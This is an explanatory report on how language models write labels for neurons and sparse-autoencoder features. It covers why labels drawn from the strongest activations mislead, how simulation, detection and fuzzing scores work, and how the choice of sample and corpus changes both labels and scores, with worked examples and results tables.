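# How labels written from a feature's strongest activations mislead, and how to test them

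## How a language model writes a label for a neuron or feature

Automated interpretability is the use of one language model to describe what the internal parts of another respond to. A model can have hundreds of thousands or millions of these parts, too many for people to examine, so researchers have a second model write a short phrase for each, such as "legal clauses". In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) credit the approach to a team at OpenAI that labelled every neuron of an older model in 2023. Papers call the phrase an explanation, an interpretation or a description. This report uses "label" for all three.

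Labeling a neuron or feature this way usually involves three roles. The subject model is the one under study, and the explainer is the language model that writes the label. The scorer is a language model that uses the label to predict where the neuron or feature will be active, which lets researchers grade the label. One model can fill more than one role.

### Neurons, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers that successive layers update. Each layer has a feed-forward block that processes each token's list separately, and a neuron is one of the intermediate numbers this block computes. Its value at a given token is called its activation, and Feldhus and Kopf count the neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero. For example, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to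 colour words might have activations of 0, 0, 0 and 6 on the four tokens of "the sky turned pink".

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated patterns. This is probably because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Labels for the same neuron can therefore differ, as they do on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels. For the first neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a label about personal names or locations. GPT-5, using the same prompt format, wrote one that combines mentions of a particular NBA player with runs of repeated numerals.

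A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual way round the problem. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the subject model's internal state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which the SAE learns in the process. If x is the list of numbers at one token, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec.

The first step expands x into a much longer list f, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The second step builds an approximation x̂ of x from the remaining entries. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once, so typically fewer than 1% of the entries in f are non-zero at any token. Each entry is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation. At the token "algebra", an SAE might represent the state as a large amount of a mathematics feature, a smaller amount of a school-subjects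 feature and traces of a few others.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give two typical cases: a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and one that fires on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". Some features fire very rarely, such as one labeled "the name 'Max'" on Neuronpedia, which is active on 0.010% of tokens. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* describes decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports 16 million for GPT-4. None of these features comes with a name, because nothing in the training refers to meaning. A person or a model has to look at where a feature fires and work out what the cases have in common.

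### The OpenAI procedure of 2023

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) presented the method that most later work adapts. It used GPT-4 both to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL and to score the explanations. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

The team first ran a corpus through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they then selected the excerpts containing the highest single activations. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the corpus was 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data, and that the team selected five per neuron. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on the team's paper, gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. GPT-4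 received the selected excerpts with one token and its activation on each line, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* reproduces one result, a neuron that "fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

To grade the label, the team gave it to a fresh instance of GPT-4 together with excerpts that had played no part in writing it. The model in this role, which the paper calls the simulator, predicted an activation for each token from the label alone. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predicted ones s, taken over all tokens t:

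r = Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(s_t − s̄)²]

where ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the neuron, and a score near 0 means that the label was no help.

The team could also run a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's real activations inside GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. The "ablation score" is 1 minus the ratio of this shift to the shift from holding the neuron at its average value, so a label that predicts no better than the average scores zero. The score takes a lot of computation, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the team mostly used correlation instead, having found it a reasonable proxy.

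The team showed the explainer only the strongest cases because, in its trials, highly activating excerpts worked better than random ones. Scoring was difficult because neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain almost no activity to predict, and because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description. The team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix top-activating excerpts with random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the test set had ten excerpts per neuron, five of each kind.

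Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported "over 1,000" neurons with labels scoring at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 in the released data. Both figures are well under 1% of the total. The average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores rose slowly with a more capable explainer and fell sharply with a larger subject model, and GPT-4's labels were still worse than those written by people. OpenAI judged many of the well-explained neurons not very interesting. Huang and colleagues audited a sample of the high-scoring labels and found that even a high score was weak evidence that a label was accurate.

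OpenAI acknowledged three limits. A short phrase may be unable to capture a neuron that represents many concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. The method also describes only what activates a neuron, not its effect on the model. A neuron that fires on full stops could help the model produce a capital letter next or count sentences, and the excerpts would look the same in both cases. Since a label records a correlation in one body of text, even a high-scoring label could fail on a different kind of text.

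### What the explainer receives today

The OpenAI team also tried labelling directions, which are weighted mixtures of neurons. It searched for them by writing a label for a random mixture, adjusting the mixture to fit the label better, and repeating. In layer 10 this raised the average score from 0.147 to 0.718, but the search was optimizing the same score that the team then reported. SAEs produce thousands of such mixtures without using labels, and researchers almost immediately applied the 2023 procedure to them. *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026) still treats it as the standard "bottom-up" approach, but cites work finding that the labels are too broad, match the feature poorly, don't distinguish it from its neighbours, or leave out its effect on the model's output.

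The layout of the prompt changed early on. Lee and colleagues pointed out that a column of tokens and numbers takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself and is hard for a person to follow. They instead showed the explainer ordinary text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.21 with GPT-3.5 as explainer, but the layout made no significant difference with GPT-4.

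Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, uses natural text too. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe its pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text and gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. They put markers around the tokens on which the feature fired and listed the activation strengths after the excerpt. They drew the excerpts from across the feature's range of activation, not only from the top, and put the cost at $200 for a million features. The library's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, now also offers a "contrastive" explainer. In the sample settings, its prompt includes up to 15 activating excerpts and up to five similar excerpts that leave the feature inactive.

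Neuronpedia has kept a version of the OpenAI prompt, called *oai_token-act-pair*, and added its own, which Lin (2025) describes in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. The newer explainer receives the tokens on which the feature peaks, the tokens immediately after them, a short stretch of text around each peak, and the top positive logits, which are the tokens whose probability the feature most directly raises in the model's next prediction. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, each stretch of text is 24 tokens long and the explainer receives ten logits. For one feature, the old prompt produced a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new one produced "cities". For another, the label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because every peak came just before the digit 8. Lin concedes that an explainer working largely from lists of tokens may miss subtler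 patterns in longer text, though he had not yet found a case.

Such a label can rest on very little evidence. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, a later variant for more capable explainers, uses the same inputs with fewer instructions. For one feature, the site has published the explainer's working in place of a label. The ten peak tokens for that feature include "locked" four times and "time" twice, so the model had only six different words to guess a pattern from. Apart from the logits, everything in the prompt came from the feature's strongest activations.

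Research papers now often give the labeling model excerpts with a range of activation strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) used up to ten top-activating excerpts plus five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. This range is broader than in the 2023 method, but half of a full set of 30 excerpts still comes from the strongest quarter.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

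Three scores appear throughout this literature. The simulation score is the correlation described above: the scorer predicts a strength for every token, and the result is compared with the unit's true activations. ("Unit" means a neuron or a feature, where the difference does not matter.)

Detection is a simpler method in which the scorer reads the label and some whole excerpts, then judges whether the unit is active anywhere in each one. In its 2024 account of detection, EleutherAI ranked the unit's non-zero activations by strength, split them into tenths (deciles), and drew five excerpts from each. It added 20 random excerpts on which the unit stayed at zero.

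Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right words. The scorer sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the correct places. EleutherAI made its incorrect examples by marking other tokens in activating excerpts, while Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* describes a version that marks random tokens in non-activating excerpts. It is worth running both fuzzing and detection, because a label that names the right tokens but omits the context the feature needs to activate can do well on fuzzing and poorly on detection.

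Detection and fuzzing scores are on a different scale from simulation scores. EleutherAI reported detection and fuzzing as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating cases, so guessing earns 0.5, while guessing on simulation earns about zero. Detection and fuzzing became popular largely because they cost less. Paulo and colleagues estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing for 100,000 features with Llama 70B as scorer, against about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

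### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A label is in effect a prediction: the unit will fire on text that fits these words, and on no other text. Huang and colleagues turned that into two measures. Take a set of test inputs, and let "hits" be the inputs that fit the label and also make the unit fire. Then

precision = hits / all inputs that fit the label
recall = hits / all inputs on which the unit fires.

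EleutherAI illustrates the difference with a feature that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample contains 100 uses of "stop", of which 12 follow "don't" and 8 follow "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers all 20 firings, so its recall is 1, but it is too broad because it also covers 80 uses where the feature doesn't fire, which lowers its precision to 0.2. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has a precision of 1 but is too narrow, because it covers only 12 of the 20 firings, a recall of 0.6. A label can be both too broad and too narrow if it covers some texts where the unit is inactive and misses others where it fires.

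Researchers use "sensitivity" in two senses. Paulo and colleagues write that labels from top examples have "higher specificity, but lower sensitivity", where sensitivity has its usual statistical meaning, the label's recall. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use the word for a property of the feature, which they measure without using a label. They give a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature fires, such as mentions of watermelon, have it write ten similar texts, and count the share on which the feature fires again. This measure is closer to precision than to recall, because it starts from texts that should activate the feature and checks whether they do. Low sensitivity in Paulo's sense means that the label has left something out, whereas in Tian's sense it means that the feature fires inconsistently on similar texts, which rewording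 the label to cover more text will not fix.

### Selected by strength, read as a description of everything

Labels written from top examples can mislead because of how the examples are chosen. Researchers rank a unit's firings by strength and show the explainer only the top few, but readers then take the label as a description of all the unit's firing. OpenAI wrote that a label scoring 0.8 accounted, according to GPT-4, for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", but The Decoder left out "top" and reported that the same labels explained most of the neuron's activation behaviour. The explainer can write a label that is too narrow because it doesn't see the weaker firings, where a second meaning or a looser form of the first may appear. It also doesn't see near misses, texts that resemble the excerpts but leave the unit inactive, so it has little to stop it from writing a label that is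 too broad. The credits of the 2023 paper record that Leo Gao, one of its authors, noticed overly broad labels during the project. Human checkers don't necessarily see the missing cases either, since crowdsourced evaluations typically use only the highest-activating inputs, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Top Activations*.

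## Choosing which examples the explainer sees

A unit can fire on thousands of excerpts, but researchers show the explainer at most a few dozen. They usually take the excerpts with the strongest activations, draw at random from all the excerpts on which the unit fires, or rank those excerpts by activation and draw the same number from each decile.

### The case for each choice

A feature's strongest examples show the explainer the clearest pattern. EleutherAI observed in 2024 that weak activations tend to have less to do with the concept a feature has captured. Leaving them out removes noise and makes the labels short and specific. Showing the explainer only top examples is still common. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives GPT-4 five of a feature's 20 strongest text fragments, and *SAEVerbalizer* ranks the examples stored on Neuronpedia by peak activation and keeps up to 12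 after removing duplicates.

A random sample includes different kinds of firings roughly as often as they occur, so it suits a label meant to describe the unit's usual behaviour. But if the strongest firings are a small minority, a sample of a few dozen can miss them.

Drawing examples from every decile of activation strength guarantees that the explainer sees both strong and weak cases. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses this method with 40 excerpts, four from each decile. Each decile contains the same number of firings, so any given firing has the same chance of selection as in a random draw of the same size. The only advantage over a random draw is that the method rules out unlucky samples that come mostly from one part of the range.

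One compromise is MaxAct\*, a labelling method from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025). According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), it stores a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and samples 15 of them uniformly. EleutherAI tried another, mixing 20 excerpts from the top 200 with 20 from the whole range.

### A worked example: snow and dogs

Suppose a unit fires on 10,000 contexts in a corpus. In 300 of them, the text is about snow and the activation is near 9. In the other 9,700, the text is about dogs and the activation is near 4. The activations in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, so the two ranges hardly overlap.

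The 20 excerpts with the strongest activations are all about snow. The explainer labels the feature "snow", which fits every excerpt it received but covers only 300 of the feature's 10,000 activations, a recall of 3%.

If we draw 40 contexts at random, each has a 97% chance of being about dogs, so the sample contains no snow with probability 0.97^40, or about 0.30. If we instead draw four from each decile, snow can only come from the top decile, because all the snow contexts rank among the strongest 1,000. They make up 30% of that decile, so four draws miss them with probability 0.7^4, or about 0.24.

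| Sample | Snow contexts, on average | Chance of missing snow | Chance of missing dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 at random | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 from each decile | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 15 from the top 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 20 from the top 200, plus 20 at random | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |

Even when a broad sample contains snow, the explainer may ignore it. About two times in three, a random or decile sample of 40 contexts has at most one snow context, and a single one is easy to dismiss as an oddity. Paulo and colleagues even told their explainer, in its prompt, that it didn't need to mention uninformative examples.

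Both compromises work here only because of this unit's particular context counts and activation strengths. If the unit fired on 100,000 contexts in the same proportions, the strongest 1,000 would all be about snow, and 15 draws from them would miss the dogs. If the 300 snow contexts were instead near 4 and the dogs near 9, only the mixture's 20 random draws could find the snow, and they would miss it 54% of the time. Any single sample can miss a topic, but a larger one is less likely to. Drawing 99 random contexts, or nine from each decile, brings the chance of missing the snow below 5%.

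The score may not show what a label leaves out, either. Suppose a perfect scorer judges 100 activating contexts, ten from each decile, and 100 unrelated ones. Given the label "snow", it recognises about three of the activating contexts and rejects all the unrelated ones, so its accuracy is 0.515. Given "dogs", its accuracy is 0.985, even though that label misses the contexts that activate the unit most strongly.

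### The three choices on real features

Paulo and colleagues compared the three methods on more than 500 features from a 131,000-feature SAE trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label from the usual 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, then graded it on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones.

They used detection, fuzzing and the embedding score, which takes less compute. For the embedding score, a small model turns the label and each excerpt into lists of numbers. The score is the probability that an activating excerpt lies closer to the label than a non-activating one does. Guessing earns about 0.5 on all three measures. The table gives the median feature's score.

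| Source of excerpts | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Deciles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Labels assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Broader sampling improves scores only slightly, though Paulo and colleagues call the improvement significant. The median fuzzing and detection scores rise by 0.02 to 0.04, while the scores of the middle half of features span about 0.2. Top examples did better on the embedding score. Random and decile sampling gave nearly the same results, as expected, since both select each firing with equal probability.

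The methods differ more clearly in the mistakes they produce. With labels from top examples, the scorer was better at rejecting non-activating text, but its accuracy on activating text fell more towards the lower deciles than it did with labels from broad samples. The test gave every decile equal weight, which favours broad samples. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest excerpts would not have shown the weakness of top-example labels.

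Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. In 2024 EleutherAI compared labels written from the top 10, 20 or 40 excerpts, samples of the top 200, random samples of several sizes and the mixture described above. For GPT-2 features, labels written from the top examples alone were narrow and scored worse than labels written from the whole range of activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that labels written from top examples scored much lower on random fragments alone than on a mixture of top and random fragments. Part of that drop probably occurs because a sparse feature rarely activates on random text.

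Two features in the appendix of Paulo and colleagues' paper show how each method can fail. The labels below are shortened.

| Feature | Source of excerpts | Label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Top examples | "The concept of a buffer, referring to something that separates, shields, or protects" | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | Whole range | Words for separation in space or time, or colloquial words such as "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
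| Food | Top examples | "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved, often mentioning leftovers" | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | "Tokens often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity" | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The buffer feature's label was too narrow because the top examples gave the explainer no sign of "buff" or "Buffy". With the food feature, the explainer was shown a broad sample and missed a pattern that was obvious among the strongest excerpts. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it requires a description of what the examples have in common and doesn't allow lists of possible interpretations. An explainer given 40 mixed excerpts may therefore write a remark about grammar that fits nearly any text.

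Paulo and colleagues picked these two features as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often either failure happens. But detection differs by 0.19 in one case and 0.35 in the other, in opposite directions, so the choice of examples can matter far more for a single feature than the medians suggest. Anyone who needs a reliable label for a particular unit could have the explainer write one from top examples and another from a broad sample, then look more closely at the excerpts if the two labels disagree.

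### The corpus

All these methods can select only from text in the corpus. Before automated labelling, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described dated historical events. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

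In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. But the pattern often changed with the corpus, and a neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced patterns about as often, in 27 of 33 sets. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents that theme. The study used one number per sentence from BERT's final layer, so these figures may not apply to SAE features, which fire far more selectively.

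A similar problem appears with SAE features. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled the same features separately on four corpora: the Pile (a mixture of text types), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and code from GitHub. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and gave the explainer the ten sequences that activated each feature most strongly. For one Pythia feature, the label from the Pile was about descriptions of products and services, while the label from Wikipedia was about "disclosures, revelations, or directives". The first label had a simulation score of 0.81 and the second 0.44.

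However, the score does not always fall when the label changes. An Apertus feature received labels about headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub. All four labels had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82, each on its own corpus. The labels differed less for a Pythia feature, which was labelled as bacteria and disease on the text corpora and as computer viruses on code. Those labels could describe a broader idea of infection, but only someone who had seen several corpora would think of it.

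The corpus also determines which features fire often enough to label. In the large Gemma SAE, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never fired on their sample of web text when they ran it through the model in batches of 256 tokens. With batches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, the share fell to 5%. With text closer to the SAE's training data, it was 1% even at 256 tokens. Among features that did fire, the corpus made little difference to the median detection score, which was 0.74 on the web text and 0.76 on the closer match. The labels could still differ between corpora, as the Apertus feature's four labels did despite their similar scores.

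### Excerpt length, number of examples and activation strengths

Paulo and colleagues also varied the length of the excerpts in the explainer's prompt, which did not significantly change the scores. They still expected 32-token excerpts to be too short for features that respond to something spread over a longer passage. Longer excerpts would have meant showing fewer of them or paying for a more capable explainer.

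The position of the excerpt also matters. *SAEVerbalizer* takes up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes the target token and up to 32 tokens before it. Models such as GPT-2 process text from left to right, so nothing after the target token can have caused the activation, and the second layout includes only tokens that could have. But it leaves out the text that follows, which can be the best clue to a feature that mainly affects the model's next word.

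More examples helped a little, up to a point:

| Excerpts shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

For top examples, the benefit may end sooner. *Circuit Insights* cites earlier work that found little improvement beyond five to ten. That makes sense if the strongest excerpts resemble one another, because an eleventh excerpt about snow adds nothing to the first ten. In a broad sample, extra excerpts make a rare pattern more likely to appear, but including it in the label barely changes the score, since a label that misses 3% of firings loses only about 0.015 in accuracy. The levelling-off at 40 therefore suggests that a longer prompt won't raise scores much, but 40 excerpts may still miss some of what the unit responds to.

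Showing the explainer activation strengths made almost no difference. Median fuzzing and detection scores were 0.76 and 0.74 when the strengths were listed after each excerpt, and both were 0.01 lower when they weren't. Asking the explainer to reason step by step left fuzzing at 0.76, lowered detection to 0.73 and took much longer. EleutherAI had found in 2024 that extra information of this kind didn't significantly improve scores, and that explainers tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. Both results come from 2024 Llama models, and a more capable explainer might use the information better.

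Changing the explainer affected scores about as much as changing the excerpts. Replacing Llama 70B with the 8B version lowered the fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.70. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human labeller scored about the same as Llama 70B, although the human labelled only 100 features. Label length can also matter. When van der Ben and colleagues limited labels to ten words, simulation and detection scores fell on Apertus but hardly changed on Pythia.

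### How far the settings move scores

Besides the corpus, van der Ben and colleagues varied three settings, one at a time. They drew five different sets of excerpts, used two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini) and reworded each label three times. For each setting, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score when the setting changes, and they treat values below 0.5 as poor. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

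| Setting varied | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Draw of excerpts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

Rewording a label hardly affected these two scores, but changing the corpus or drawing new excerpts could completely change how the features ranked. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the best ten on another no more than expected by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these settings together account for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE does, so comparing two SAEs on one corpus and one draw can't reliably show which is better.

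The result for draws is weaker evidence about labels than it appears, because the labels often stayed the same from draw to draw. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly identical labels about algebraic equations, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute this variation to the excerpts used for scoring, not to the label. Each draw also took its ten excerpts from the feature's 100 strongest, so the study did not compare top examples with random or decile sampling.

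Differences due to luck should mostly cancel out over the 239 Pythia features in this test, but the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 on one draw to 0.52 on another. The same two draws were also the lowest and highest on Apertus. This suggests that something shared by all the features in a draw also affected the scores, perhaps how the test was set up. The printed simulation prompt also calls for one number per text, while OpenAI's method predicts one per token, so each correlation probably uses much less data.

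For some features, the draw changed the label. An Apertus feature was labeled "proper nouns" on one draw, biographical information on another and names followed by a brief description on a third. Van der Ben and colleagues used a model to rate how similar labels were in meaning. On average, labels for the same Pythia feature had a similarity of 0.94 after rewording, 0.89 across draws, 0.85 across explainers and 0.84 across corpora. Of the settings they tested, the corpus seems to change the label itself most. They describe all of these similarities as high, but one Apertus feature's four labels, which ranged from headings to passive verbs to assembly language and which they say have no obvious common concept, had a similarity of 0.81. An average of 0.84 across corpora could therefore include many labels that disagree.

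Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers report the name, size and subject matter of the corpus, the number of excerpts and how the researchers selected them (for example, the top ten from a pool of 100), the number of draws, and the exact version of the explainer. Someone judging a label needs the same details, because "snow" based on the top 20 excerpts is a very different claim about a unit from "snow" based on 40 random ones.

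## Checking weaker activations and second meanings

A label written from a unit's strongest activations may also fit the weaker ones, but this has to be checked. A researcher can sort the unit's activations by strength, read samples from the whole range, and see whether a single description still fits the weakest ones.

### Reading a unit bin by bin

The checker starts with a record of the unit's activation on every token of a large corpus. After setting aside the zeros, the checker divides the remaining range into bins, draws about ten random excerpts from each, and writes down what the excerpts in each bin have in common. Doing this before reading the existing label helps, because someone who expects "snow" will notice every mention of winter. In a stricter version, the checker mixes in excerpts where the unit's activation is zero, hides the activations, and has a second person or a model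 judge which excerpts fit the label. The checker then calculates the share that fits in each bin.

Bins can hold equal numbers of activations, as deciles do, or cover equal ranges of activation. The choice matters when the strongest activations are rare. The imaginary unit in the previous section fired on snow 300 times, near 9, and on dogs 9,700 times, near 4. Its top decile contains 1,000 contexts, of which 700 are about dogs, so snow looks like a minority theme. If we divide the scale from 0 to 12 into eight equal bins, the top three contain about 280 snow contexts and two or three dog contexts, while the bins below 6 contain almost only dog contexts. Equal-width bins make a change of meaning easier to see, although the highest ones may hold only a few examples.

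If the lower bins show the same pattern as the top, the label can stay as it is. If they show a broader pattern, the label needs broader wording or separate descriptions of the strong and weak cases. If they show an unrelated pattern, the feature needs a second label. If a reader finds no pattern, the weak activations may be noise, or the pattern may be too subtle to show in ten excerpts. In either case, the label should state the activation strength above which it applies.

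The result also depends on the corpus, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. A theme that fills the top bin on one corpus may appear in the middle bins on another, or not at all. Repeating the check on a second corpus is a sensible precaution, even though BERT is now mainly of historical interest.

### Neurons in image models

The best-documented case of a unit whose meaning changes with activation strength comes from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) divided each neuron's activations into eight equal-width bins and plotted the share of images in each bin that belonged to each category. For neuron 136, the highest bins contain images of snow and skiing, while lower bins contain images of dogs and similar animals. Labelling methods that use only the top images describe the snow and miss the dogs. The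 two subjects may be related, since a photograph of a dog sled contains both, but "snow" still poorly describes most of the images in the lower bins.

Other neurons pass the check. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its range, with different kinds of bird at different strengths. "Birds" is therefore a fair label, but a label naming only the kind of bird in the top images would be too narrow.

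La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, examined the same problem in a more systematic way. Earlier methods for image models compared a neuron with a set of annotated concepts, but only where its activation was in the top 0.5%. La Rosa and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. For each range they searched for the best formula of up to three concepts, such as "black OR blue OR sky". They judged a formula L by how well it overlapped with the neuron's activity in that range:

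IoU = |M ∩ S| / |M ∪ S|

Here M is the set of image locations where the activation falls in the range, and S is the set of locations that people annotated with concepts satisfying L. A score of 1 means that M and S are identical.

Some neurons narrowed in meaning as their activation rose. Neuron 455 of ResNet18, a smaller image classifier, responded to streets in more and more specific settings. Other neurons changed meaning completely. Neuron 368 had labels about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic across the full range. Mu and Andreas had earlier reported 31% for the highest activations alone. The comparison is rough, because the judgements are subjective and because a neuron with five labels has more chances to show a mismatch than a neuron with one.

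Some labels for weak activations also meant very little. In the lowest range, 93% of neurons received a label that was mostly a list of colours or very general things. The share was 37% in the next range and 1% or less in the three higher ranges. La Rosa and colleagues also ran the procedure on untrained networks and got the same kind of label in all five ranges. They concluded that the search defaults to these labels when activations are random.

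Anyone labelling weak activations in a language model can use that control by having the explainer label random excerpts with random tokens marked. If its label for a real unit's lowest activation bin looks much like the labels it gives the random excerpts, that label is not evidence of a second meaning.

### Features in language models

In published examples from text, a feature's weaker activations more often broaden the original subject than switch to an unrelated one. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two examples from a model that sorts news stories. One feature's strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while those between 1.58 and 2.02 concern international conflict in general. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but only some of its activations in a lower range relate to spacecraft. The paper calls this pattern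 common but does not count how often it occurs.

Anthropic found the same in an SAE for its 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature's strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The label "Landmarks, most strongly the Golden Gate Bridge" would cover more of these activations than "the Golden Gate Bridge". A feature for transport infrastructure fires weakly on text even less related to its main subject, such as instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

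These are individual cases, chosen because they were easy to describe. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. An explainer wrote each label from strongly activating examples. A scorer then received the label and three new examples, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and had to rank them by activation strength. Guessing gets the whole order right about 17% of the time.

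Zhang and Wang compared features by "dominance", meaning the share of all SAE activation on an input that comes from one feature:

ρ_i(x) = |f_i(x)| / Σ_j |f_j(x)|

Zhang and Wang averaged this over inputs and used the result to divide each SAE's features into quarters. With labels for the most dominant quarter, 61.8% of triples were ranked correctly, compared with 64.1% for the rest. They attribute the lower score to polysemanticity that ordinary tests missed in the features that matter most for explaining the model.

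The average gap is small, and 65% of the SAEs showed it. The gap was larger in two designs that keep only a fixed number of the largest features (5.1 and 5.9 points), and two other designs showed no significant gap. It persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer labels, matched features by how often they fired, and swapped the explainer and the scorer. A feature with one meaning can also get a low ranking score if that meaning is hard to put into words, so they ran a separate test on 210 small SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts. The dominant features in that test were also less likely to stay within a single concept.

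For 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang compared a correct label with one that swapped the strong and moderate activations. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. A test that predicts strength on a fixed scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring, the kind used in detection and fuzzing, did so for at most 22. A label can therefore do well on yes-or-no scoring even if it is wrong about which inputs activate a feature most strongly.

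### Labels with several parts

If a unit has more than one meaning, the obvious remedy is a label with more than one part. Oikarinen and Weng write the label as a weighted sum of concepts. For neuron 136 it begins

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

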